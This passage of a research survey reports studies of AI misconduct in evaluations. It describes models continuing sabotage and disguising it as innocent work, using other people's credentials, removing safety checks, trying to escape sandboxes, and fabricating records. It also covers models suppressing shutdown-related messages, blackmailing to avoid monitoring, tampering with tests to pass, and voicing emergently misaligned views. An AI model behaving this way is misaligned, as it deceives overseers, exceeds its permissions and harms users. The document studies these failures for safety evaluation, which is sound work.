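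The institute later expanded the suite to 297 scenarios and tested newer models. According to UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, none of the four Claude models sabotaged the work unprompted, and the two newest, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, almost never refused it. If the 297 scenarios were a random sample of the situations inside AI companies, models could still sabotage the work in up to about 1% of them, by the rule of three. The researchers designed the scenarios by combining features, so this limit is only a rough guide.

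The institute also started some runs partway through, with a record in which the agent appeared to have already begun a sabotage attempt. Mythos Preview actively continued the attempt 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. When Mythos Preview continued an attempt whose record included reasoning about sabotage, it presented its work as more innocent than its reasoning indicated in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The unprompted test had shown no difference in sabotage between these models.

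But the 7% applies only to an agent that inherits such a record. This could happen where several models share a job, though nobody knows how often it does. The institute is also unsure whether models that continue sabotage are more likely to start it.

*Gram* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes a similar auditor that placed Gemini models in 17 scenarios with an incentive for sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of runs, many of them because the model was overeager and committed too fully to a role or a goal. This figure can't be compared with the British result of zero, because the models and scenarios differed.

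OpenAI uses auditor agents alongside fixed tests and observation of real use because some serious failures are too rare to appear in routine traffic, some need conditions that the fixed tests don't cover, and some would do too much harm to wait for in deployment. The auditors get a lot of computing power and can change both the task and its surroundings. They have found models using other people's credentials to complete a task, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, trying to get out of a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) to recover lost data, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. In each case the model seems to have been trying to finish a job despite an obstacle, much as the coding assistant might during an outage.

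When an auditor finds a failure that the fixed tests miss, OpenAI confirms it and builds a new fixed test from it to compare later models on the same failure. OpenAI can also check whether its safeguards would have detected and contained the misconduct. It doesn't report how many attempts these discoveries took, but says it will share more results as the work matures. It also concedes that test environments that seem real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and that evidence that justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next.

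### Testing the auditors with planted faults

If an auditor finds nothing, evaluators need to know how likely it was to find a fault that existed. They can measure this by planting faults and counting how often the auditor finds them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

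Each behaviour appears in four versions. The model learned it either from example conversations or from documents describing it, and then received weaker or stronger training against admitting it. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right, and the team did 16 runs per model with each set of tools.

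The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the most useful extra tool. This tool had another model write many varied text fragments for the model under test to continue, outside the usual chat format. Results also depended heavily on how the team had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against admitting it, and 22.2% for models that had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training. On that hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

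Summaries of Petri conversations lowered the overall success rate, to 30.9%. With the summaries, the investigator succeeded in 41 of 64 runs on a model that deferred too much to users, up from 17 without them. But on a model that withheld information out of concern for animals, successes fell from 60 to 37. Investigators who read the summaries asked the model about a third as many questions of their own, and often pursued suspicions they got from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Petri's standard seeds concentrate on high-stakes sabotage, so seeds written for these milder behaviours might have worked better.

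The investigator sometimes guessed wrong even when the evidence was there. One model grew steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the Petri summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

These rates can help estimate how much reassurance an audit provides when it finds nothing. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the coding assistant has a hidden fault, and that an audit would detect such a fault 35.5% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the probability of a fault falls to 6.7% by Bayes' rule. With the best tool's detection rate of 58.0%, it falls to 4.5%. Repeating the audit helps only if different runs miss the fault for different reasons.

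The calculation assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as faults that arise by themselves, which is doubtful. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training of this kind changes a small and readable part of a model's internals, so a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that develops more diffusely. The team also confirmed that suitable prompts brought out each planted behaviour, whereas a natural fault might need a much rarer trigger. But their models had learned not to admit the behaviour, while a model with an accidental fault may describe it when asked.

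Earlier tests with planted faults also had mixed results. In one test, three of four human teams found a hidden reward-hacking objective, but in another, access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models concealing their abilities. Such detection rates seem more useful for comparing auditing tools than for estimating the chance of catching an unplanned fault.

### Which features of a situation matter

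An auditor can discover misconduct without learning what caused it. To investigate causes, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, varied 12 features of a situation independently of each other and measured how a model's propensity for misconduct (how readily it misbehaves) changed. They tested 23 models in 11 simulated environments, in 628,653 runs. In one environment, the model chooses which messages a chief executive will see and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the model.

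Six of the features are strategic, in the sense that they should matter to an agent pursuing a goal:

- whether the instructions give the model a goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what people in the company want
- whether someone plans to replace or restrict the model
- whether a person will review its actions
- whether misconduct would achieve anything
- whether its reasoning is private

The other six include instructions to avoid misconduct, instructions about acting independently, the amount of irrelevant material and the date.

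The team fitted the results with a logistic regression,

p/(1 − p) = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂),

where p is the probability of misconduct, b is a baseline for one model in one environment, and each c is the effect of one feature's setting. The left-hand side is the odds. Because the terms add up inside the exponential, each feature multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. Doubling the odds takes a rate of 1% to about 2%, or a rate of 33% to 50%.

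Järviniemi and colleagues usually saw no misconduct in the first versions of their environments, so they modified the environments until some appeared. This can produce a false result. Researchers might adjust a scenario that contains a threat to the model until the model misbehaves. If they then remove the threat, misconduct will probably fall even if the threat had nothing to do with it, because they tuned the rest of the scenario with the threat in place. Järviniemi's team reduced this risk by testing each modification on randomly chosen models and combinations of features.

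The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict over goals, telling it not to act against people's wishes, and telling it how independently to act. Where adding a goal or a conflict clearly affected a model in a given environment, it increased misconduct 92% of the time. Whether misconduct would achieve anything had little effect. This is some evidence that the models were not calculating consequences, though the hints about consequences were often much subtler than the paragraphs describing a conflict. For most models, the strategic features accounted for 30% to 70% of what the equation explained.

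Conflicts over goals had their largest effects on the Claude 4.5 models, mainly because of one environment, in which a user asks the model to send an e-mail opposing a purchase of computer chips. The models almost always complied when there was no conflict, but often asked the user for confirmation when there was one, which counted as misconduct because the decision was urgent. When the team excluded the four environments where the misconduct was most debatable, the effects of goals and conflicts became much smaller for the more capable half of the models. The direction of the effects stayed about as consistent as before.

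### Predicting untested combinations

The 12 features can be combined in more than 7 million ways, so almost all combinations are untested in any given environment. The equation still gives a prediction for each. If a conflict doubles the odds of misconduct and the absence of review raises them by 50%, the two together should triple the odds, which would raise a 1% rate to about 2.9%.

This assumes that the features don't interact. If they do, the true rate could be much higher or lower than predicted. For example, the absence of review might matter only when the model has a reason to misbehave. Järviniemi and colleagues made only one exploratory check for such interactions, testing whether the usefulness of misconduct matters more in certain circumstances, and found nothing significant.

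To check how well the equation fits, they took a few pairs of model and environment and ran the same configurations 30 times each to measure how predictable the behaviour was. Even with added features specific to each environment, the equation captured only about half of the predictable variation on average, and the 12 standard features alone often captured much less. These effects are therefore a reasonable basis for guessing which of two new combinations in a familiar environment is riskier, but not for forecasting the rate.

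Misconduct is even harder to predict in a new environment, because the baseline b has to come from runs in that environment. GPT-5 showed no misconduct in 5,309 runs across ten of the environments. In the eleventh, where it had to compile a review, it failed to point out an incorrect automated decision in 30% of 2,248 runs. Some of these failures may have been confusion about the task, but nobody could have predicted them from the other ten results. A developer might likewise learn that pressure to finish doubles the coding assistant's odds of misconduct, but still not know the rate in an environment where the assistant can change live systems.

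### Contrived scenarios and unusual situations

A common objection to adversarial tests is that their scenarios are too contrived to reveal anything about real use. Models do sometimes react more to the shape of a story than to its content. In Anthropic's early work with Petri, some models tried to report a company for "wrongdoing" that was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Järviniemi and colleagues add that a scenario built to make a model resist shutdown may only show that clever inputs can make it do almost anything. Repeating the test without the threat of shutdown helps to show whether the model was responding to that threat. The distinction matters less for protection against attackers, since they can write contrived scenarios too.

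Researchers have also tried to make the scenarios less contrived. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) uses seeds rewritten with more concrete detail and adds a classifier that sends implausible moves back to the auditor for rewriting. In tests on 10 models, evaluation awareness among the Claude models fell by a median of 21.7% with the new seeds, 37.2% with the classifier and 47.3% with both. These are relative reductions, and they count only awareness that the models put into words.

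For most of the 10 models, misconduct rates stayed broadly similar in the more realistic scenarios. Several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. The transcripts suggested that some models never noticed the opportunity for misconduct, because the more realistic scenarios hid it among mundane material, so the drop may not reflect better behaviour.

Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by the environment, such as an implausible tool result, from suspicion caused by the task itself. To separate the two, they ran everyday tasks from their own institute's use of Claude Code through their simulator. When shown a simulated and a real transcript, the best model identified the simulated one only 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios remained easy to recognise, and the models often cited the scenarios' high stakes as the reason.

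Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor real standing instructions, tools and code. In tests for reward hacking, a judge model then mistook the audit for the real conversation in 32.8% of comparisons, up from 4.6%, but the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. In a scenario about avoiding shutdown, the judge made this mistake in only 19.3% of comparisons, even with both real resources and a rewritten seed.

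The usual reply to the objection is that rare, high-stakes situations look strange even when they are real. Kissane and colleagues found some support for this when they showed Sonnet 4.5 pairs of genuine conversations and asked which was the test, and it tended to pick the ones with harmful requests. A model that takes high-stakes inputs for tests may therefore do the same in a real emergency. Souly and colleagues argue that a test is still representative if the model would be just as likely to take the same tasks for tests in deployment.

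This reply doesn't cover clues that exist only in tests. Dish, an add-on to the third version of Petri, removes some of them by running the model inside the software that surrounds it in real use. But the auditor still makes up most of the tool results, as Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains. Models also don't always suspect a test as often in real use. When Kissane and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 harmful requests that people had really sent, it mentioned the possibility of a test in about 1% of its responses. In the British sabotage scenarios, with its reasoning switched on, it did so 36.3% of the time. The real requests were single chat messages and the scenarios were long pieces of research work, so the task may explain part of the gap. To find out how much, evaluators would need records of real high-stakes work, which are scarce.

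## Experiments in which models behaved well in training and differently elsewhere

In controlled experiments, researchers train a model in one setting, check that it behaves well there, then change the setting and measure how its behaviour changes. Early experiments used simple video games, and recent ones use large language models.

### A coin that was always in the same place

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens the ones that earn reward. In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the team put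 the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

This is goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit in new conditions of a goal that matched the intended one only in training. It differs from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. To make the distinction exact, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes:

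p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible devices d

A device is a rule of behaviour that has no goal. p_agent is the sum of the observed path's probabilities under each possible goal, and p_device is the same sum over devices. Each probability is weighted by how plausible that goal or device seemed beforehand (η). Goal misgeneralisation has occurred if the agent earns little reward in the new conditions and p_agent is on average larger than p_device.

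In the training levels, "reach the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward, so no test on such levels could have shown which goal the agent had learned. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made the agent much less likely to ignore it. The same change would have improved the test, because a sample of 1,000 levels would include about 20 with a moved coin, enough to expose an agent that usually ignores it.

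Adding a little variety to training helped less in a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. It still relied on location when the cheese's position in training varied within a small region around the corner. In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. The training didn't establish whether colour or shape mattered, so it isn't clear that this was a mistake.

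The reward in CoinRun was correct, since only the coin scored. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) emphasise that an agent trained on a correct objective may still not learn the intended goal. In one of their examples, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know. During training, a partner visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the team substituted a partner that used a wrong order, the agent kept following and losing points, even though it could observe its losses. Doing nothing would usually have scored 0 or 1, so the agent's skill at navigation made the outcome worse.

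A system's own success can also create the new conditions. In another game, Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for collecting apples and penalised it when monsters caught it. Shields protected the agent but earned no reward. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present, so shields were worth collecting. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had encountered situations without monsters and did not have this problem. Something similar could happen if a developer tests a coding assistant only on short tasks and customers then let it work for longer.

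Shah and colleagues found a harmless case in a language model too. They prompted Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, with ten examples of arithmetic in which the computer first asks for the values of two unknowns. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model output "What's 6?"

### Equal test scores, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) described a more general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models with about the same error on fresh data from the training distribution. If the procedure distinguishes between these models only by that error, which one it produces is arbitrary. The models may have learned rules that agree on the training distribution but disagree elsewhere.

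Some failures in new conditions have a cause other than underspecification, which makes models from the same training procedure differ from one another. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks did help predict cancer in the data, so any model with the best possible score would use them, and repeating the training would reproduce the fault.

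The team trained a system several times, varying only details that left its ordinary test score unchanged, such as the random seed, which determines the network's starting values. They then put the models through stress tests. Some compared performance across groups of people, some used data that differed from the training data in a specific way, and others altered a single input to see whether the output changed when it shouldn't. The team worked with production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and prediction from health records. In every application, models with equivalent ordinary scores behaved differently in the stress tests.

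Stress-test results for one version of the coding assistant may therefore not hold for the next, even if the two versions differ only in their random seed and handle the same 100,000 ordinary requests equally well. The developer has to repeat the stress tests for each version.

### Training that selects a ready-made policy

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built language models in which they could control this kind of failure. A policy is a rule for responding to inputs, and theirs are conditional, because each responds differently to different kinds of task. A mixture of N policies answers a prompt x with reply y with probability

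π(y | x) = w₁π₁(y | x) + … + w_Nπ_N(y | x),

where the weights w add up to 1. In effect, the model picks a policy at random and then follows it.

The simplest experiment uses two policies, Alice and Bob. Every prompt is a multiple-choice science question labelled either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. Each reply begins with the policy's name, so the researchers can see which policy is active. They wrote both policies' replies to 375 questions under both labels, and trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to imitate the resulting 1,500 transcripts. The trained model replied as Alice and as Bob about half the time each.

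The team next applied reinforcement learning using only questions with label A, rewarding correct answers regardless of which name the model used. The model came to reply as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on the same questions rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B. Training on label B instead led the model to reply as Bob and perform very badly under label A. Lost scientific knowledge does not explain these failures, because the Alice and Bob policies could each answer the questions under their own label.

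A simple calculation shows why this happens. Write each weight as wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ)/Σ exp(ηⱼ), so that training can adjust the numbers η freely. If policy i earns an average reward rᵢ on the training tasks, the mixture earns r̄ = Σ wᵢrᵢ, and the slope of r̄ with respect to ηᵢ is

wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

Training therefore strengthens policies that do better than the current average and weakens the rest. If Alice and Bob each start with a weight of 0.5, and Alice earns 0.6 under label A while Bob earns nothing, the average is 0.3. The slopes are 0.15 for Alice and −0.15 for Bob. As training continues, Bob's weight approaches zero.

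This formula doesn't include what a policy does outside the training tasks. A third policy, Carol, that answers correctly under both labels would earn exactly as much as Alice under label A. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that when two policies are equally good, training increases the ratio of the larger starting weight to the smaller. If Alice starts at 50%, Bob at 40% and Carol at 10%, Alice will end with more than five times Carol's weight, and the model will usually refuse under label B. The proof assumes that training changes only the weights, not the policies themselves, which is a simplification for a real network.

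The team also built a mixture of twenty policies, each of which answered under three of six labels and refused under the other three. Training on labels A, D and F selected the one policy that answered under all three. Accuracy rose to about 60% on those labels and fell to zero on B, C and E. This is an extreme version of a developer improving a model on chosen tasks and making it worse at everything else.

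A further experiment used years as labels. Each of three policies answered questions up to a cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. The model at first mostly followed the 2024 policy. Reinforcement learning on questions from 2025 moved it to the 2025 policy, and another round on questions from 2026 moved it to the 2026 policy. Each round fixed the latest failure, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero. A developer who relies on regular retraining, as in Christiano's low-stakes argument, would keep meeting new failures with a model like this. However, the design guaranteed the 2027 result, because none of the three policies answered questions from that year.

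Barzdukas and colleagues also found the basic result in models from other companies, in a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and when they replaced the artificial labels with two different question sets. They present their models as proof that a model can succeed in training and still behave differently elsewhere, but they don't expect natural failures to look much like the ones in their models. They also found it difficult to remove several artificial features at once.

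### Narrow training and broad misconduct

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report a difference between behaviour in training and elsewhere that they had not designed. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. But its behaviour also changed in conversations unrelated to code. It said that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice to a bored user, and suggested a hitman to someone fed up with their husband.

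The team calls this emergent misalignment. On eight selected questions, the trained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% before the extra training. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. A separate GPT-4o graded the answers for harmfulness and filtered out incoherent ones.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. Training on the same insecure code did not have the effect on the same questions when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect depends on the intention the training examples imply, as well as the code in them. Training on number sequences could also produce the effect if the sequences came from a model instructed to be evil, which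 often produced numbers such as 666.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. The model became broadly misaligned in every case, and subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on the reasoning model o3-mini, so the problem doesn't depend on imitating bad examples.

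The questions that revealed the change were very different from the training data but similar to those in an ordinary test. If 20% of answers are misaligned, a sample of twenty has a 99% chance of including at least one. Betley and colleagues chose their questions, so the rate in normal traffic could be much lower. But even if only one everyday request in 1,000 led to a misaligned answer, a sample of 100,000 requests would produce about 100 of them. In this case, a representative test would probably have warned the developer about a side effect that nobody would have thought to look for.

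### Misconduct that reappears in familiar contexts

A representative test can become less informative when the developer tries to fix the problem. Wang and colleagues found that mixing in enough correct examples prevented emergent misalignment on their test of 44 questions. Misalignment appeared only when at least 25% of the health answers were wrong or at least 75% of the code was insecure. Once a model was misaligned, about 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar number of correct health answers reduced them to 0.5%.

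In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested such remedies using questions that resembled the training data. In one experiment they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the team asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", and 8.7% were misaligned when the question came from a bored user on a fishing trip. The misaligned answers went well beyond bad recipes.

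For models trained on insecure code, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as Python text. The questions still had nothing to do with programming.

| Training | Misaligned answers to the usual questions | With a cue from the training data |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless chat examples | near zero | 0.41% |
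| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near zero | 7.1% |

The third row resembles what a company might do if it discovered a problem late in training and tried to correct it with good conversations. The model then passes a test made of conversations, and most of the remaining misconduct appears in a format it associates with code. The remaining rate is low, however, at 0.41%. The team sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions from three trained models, so that is about ten answers in 2,400, and nearly all the effect came from two of the questions. Chat training after the insecure code seems to have worked much better than mixing the two.

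The last row makes one of the original control experiments less reassuring. Models trained on code that users had requested for teaching had seemed harmless, but GPT-4.1 trained this way was misaligned when the question mentioned preparing a class. GPT-4o hardly showed this effect.

Whether a representative test would find these failures depends on which inputs it samples. Customers of a coding assistant often ask for output in code formats, so a sample of their requests would contain the cue in the table many times, while a sample of general conversations might not contain it. Even a large sample of coding requests would be of little use for finding the failure involving fish recipes.

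Some cues would be hard to guess. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues tried inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable or expected, so that the model has less reason to adopt it in general. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 harmless examples. The added instruction was to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the trained models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler when tested without this instruction, but did so almost every time with it. Some also did so when told never to adopt an unexpected character. With the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0% to 90% between models that differed only in their random seed.

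Looking inside a model can reveal a problem that the usual test questions miss. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features. One feature, which responds strongly to speech by morally dubious characters, was more active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. Its activity rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score on the 44 test questions was still zero. But the team already knew what kind of misconduct to look for, which a developer may not.

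### When models learn to cheat

Insecure code and poisonous recipes are unlikely to make up much of a company's training data. Reward hacking is a more realistic source of trouble, because a model can discover it by itself whenever its grading has a loophole. Wang and colleagues examined a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on programming tasks because its grader didn't detect tampering with the tests. By the end of training, it cheated about 80% of the time. A second copy, trained on the same tasks with a stricter grader, almost never tried to cheat.

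Both copies scored 0% on the 44-question test of misalignment, but the cheating model more often claimed to have an answer that it could have got only with a tool it didn't have. It was also more likely to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task. A version of GPT-4o trained on examples of cheating showed both changes too, and more often invented facts about events it couldn't know about. An evaluator who sampled only conversations like the 44 questions would have seen no difference between the cheating models and the honest ones, although they differed in work where misconduct could do real harm.

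*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found broader effects in the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Jose and Stastny used reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems whose tests had wrong expected answers, and gave the model hints about how to cheat. For comparison, they also trained models on a version of the tasks without loopholes. They then measured misalignment with Petri's artificial conversations and two workplace scenarios. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop the company from installing a system that would monitor it. In the other, it could frame a colleague to expand its own role. Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to cheat.

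This doesn't contradict the zero that Wang and colleagues recorded on simple questions. The two studies used different models, training and tests, and Jose and Stastny's scenarios gave a model more opportunity to act. Their overall score averages ten different measures, so it isn't a rate of misconduct.

Inoculation prompting worked well here. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were about the same as those of models that had never cheated. Jose and Stastny note that another team's replication found no measurable benefit. Dubiński and colleagues' results are also a reason to test what happens when the inoculating instruction, or something like it, appears in real use. They found fewer hidden failures when a model was trained on its own replies. In one experiment, repeating the exact training instruction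 led to misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on the model's own replies and 21.6% of the time after training on another model's. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. But they did not test full reinforcement learning, so the size of this risk for Jose and Stastny's models is unknown.

Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the problem before reinforcement learning began. They trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model seemed to accept this view, as it spoke more favourably of reward hacking, defended it in debate, and approved more of its own cheating. Yet after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its scores in separate runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents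 (p = 0.008). Testing what the model said about cheating would therefore have misled evaluators about how later training would affect it.

### From artificial experiments to ordinary training

These experiments show that a model can behave well in training and badly elsewhere, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens. Langosco's team chose to put every coin in the same place, and Barzdukas's team wrote the refusals into their policies. Researchers also have more reason to publish a surprising failure than a result in which a model behaved sensibly in new conditions. Emergent misalignment surprised Betley and colleagues, but even they warn that their questions may not predict a model's ability to cause harm in practice.

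The evidence for underspecification is more relevant to normal development, because D'Amour and colleagues used realistic systems and changed only details that developers usually consider unimportant. It shows that these changes can make models behave differently in new conditions, though a model that does worse on a stress test is not necessarily dangerous.

In one of the few direct comparisons with natural data, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mistakes people had made, including vulnerable code from public projects and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but they had also become somewhat incoherent, and the same happened with harmless human data. Among models that remained coherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned for every dataset. Ordinary human errors seem much less likely to cause broad misconduct than thousands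 of synthetic answers that are all wrong in the same way. The cheating version of o3-mini is harder to dismiss as artificial, because producing it took only programming tasks and a grader that didn't detect the cheating.

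## How far knowledge of training predicts behaviour in new conditions

The coding assistant's developer has information beyond the test results, because it chose the training data, the order of the training stages and the training objective. This information doesn't guarantee correct predictions about new conditions. For example, Langosco's team rewarded an agent only for reaching a coin, and the agent learned to run to the right. Knowledge of training may still justify some beliefs about untested behaviour, and the developer needs to know which beliefs it justifies and how strongly.

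An objective directly shapes behaviour only on the inputs used in training. If the developer rewarded the assistant for passing software tests on a million programming tasks, and its score rose steadily, it will very probably pass the tests on similar tasks. It will probably also exploit any loophole that was common in those tasks, as o3-mini did when its grader overlooked tampering. Its behaviour during an outage on a live database is harder to predict, because many rules would have earned the same reward in training but lead to different actions during the outage. Which rule the assistant has learned depends on what the learning process favours, and this depends on earlier training, the design of the network, the order of the stages and sometimes chance.

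### Three motives that fit the same training

Imagine that every training task came with correct and complete tests, which the assistant could run but not edit. An assistant that wants to help its users would earn full reward on these tasks. So would one that wants to score well, and one that only follows habits that happened to score, such as changing the code until no test fails. ("Motive" is a short name here for whatever in the model determines its choices, and doesn't imply humanlike desires.) In new conditions, the three motives would probably lead to different behaviour:

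| New condition | Wants to help the user | Wants to score well | Follows habits that scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the user's tests expects a wrong answer | Points out the mistake | Makes the code give the wrong answer | Changes the code until the test passes |
| The project has no tests | Checks the work another way and admits what remains unchecked | Does what a reviewer is likely to approve | Writes a few easy tests and stops when they pass |
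| The assistant can edit the tests | Leaves correct tests alone and repairs the code | Edits the tests if this is easier and nobody is likely to notice | Repairs the code, as it always has |
| A live database fails at night and has no backup | Asks before doing anything irreversible | Does whatever stops the alarm | Tries one command after another, as it did in sealed-off copies |

These predictions also depend on what the assistant believes. If it wrongly thinks a backup exists, it may destroy the database while trying to help. The motives are vague too. Scoring well could mean passing the tests, pleasing a reviewer or earning reward in later training, and a real model may combine all three.

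The table is still useful for choosing tests. Suppose the developer thinks the assistant's motive is helping with probability 70%, scoring well with probability 10% and habit with probability 20%, and that an assistant with each motive would edit the tests on a hard task with probability 1%, 60% and 5% respectively. The overall probability of tampering is then 0.7% + 6% + 1% = 7.7%. A record of 100,000 clean requests with correct, protected tests leaves the probabilities of the three motives unchanged, because the record is equally likely under each. But if the assistant edits the tests on one hard task where it is able to, the probability that it wants to score well rises to 78%. If it leaves them alone on five such tasks, that probability falls to about 0.1%, provided that it isn't behaving better because it recognises that it is being evaluated.

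A few well-chosen tasks can therefore reveal more about motives than a very large ordinary sample. The developer still needs a source for the starting figures of 70%, 10% and 20%, since the training objective doesn't provide them.

### Proofs about goals and beliefs

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that training on an objective U may produce an agent that competently pursues a different goal, V, in new conditions. The proof assumes that training may output any agent that is optimal in every condition training covers. It also assumes that training is ambiguous between U and V, meaning that exactly the same policies are best for both in each of those conditions. Finally, it assumes that V diverges substantially from U, meaning that there is some condition in which every policy that is best for V does very badly by U.

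The proof uses an agent that does whatever is best for V in every condition. Within S, its actions are also best for U, so training may output this agent. In at least one condition outside S, it performs very badly as measured by U.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that training may output any optimal agent. A real learning process favours some solutions over others, and the lemma gives no probability for the bad one. The lemma also requires perfect ambiguity, so it doesn't apply if the two goals require different actions in even one training task. It does state in general terms what Shah and colleagues had shown with examples, that a correct reward is not enough to ensure the intended goal.

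Friedl and colleagues are mainly interested in whether developers can train a model to report honestly what it believes about things they can't check. For example, developers might train a model on an engineer's labels to classify code as correct or faulty. If the engineer makes no mistakes on the training examples, the model may learn to recognise correct code, or it may learn to predict what the engineer would say. The two approaches give the same answers in training but different ones on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

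If the engineer does make mistakes in training that the model can predict, a stronger theorem applies: under some technical conditions, every model that is optimal in training will repeat those mistakes, even when it can infer the right answer. Knowledge of training supports a firm prediction about an ideal learner in this case because the mistakes occur under the conditions where the objective applied. A developer who finds predictable errors in how the assistant is graded should therefore expect the assistant to learn them.

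An earlier paper, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025), concerns beliefs instead of goals. It examines what an observer can predict about an agent from its past decisions and their results. The paper assumes that the agent acts as if it had an internal model of the world and chose the action with the highest expected utility according to that model. It also assumes that the model correctly predicts the effects of every action in the training environment, and that the observer can see the utility the agent is pursuing.

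Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. In training, 40% of patients had healthy blood pressure. Treatment A worked for all of them and B for half. The hospital now wants to use the system for people taking a second drug, which gives everyone healthy blood pressure. The training data show that A is better for the original 40%, which adds 20 percentage points to A's lead across the whole population. But the data include no cases of the other 60% with healthy blood pressure. The AI may predict that A would work for all of them and B for none, or the reverse, so its estimate of A's overall lead could be anywhere from −40 to +80 points. The observer therefore can't predict which treatment it will choose.

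In this simplified case, let z be the new condition, here healthy blood pressure. An observer can rule out B only if

P(success with A and z) − P(success with B and z) > 1 − P(z),

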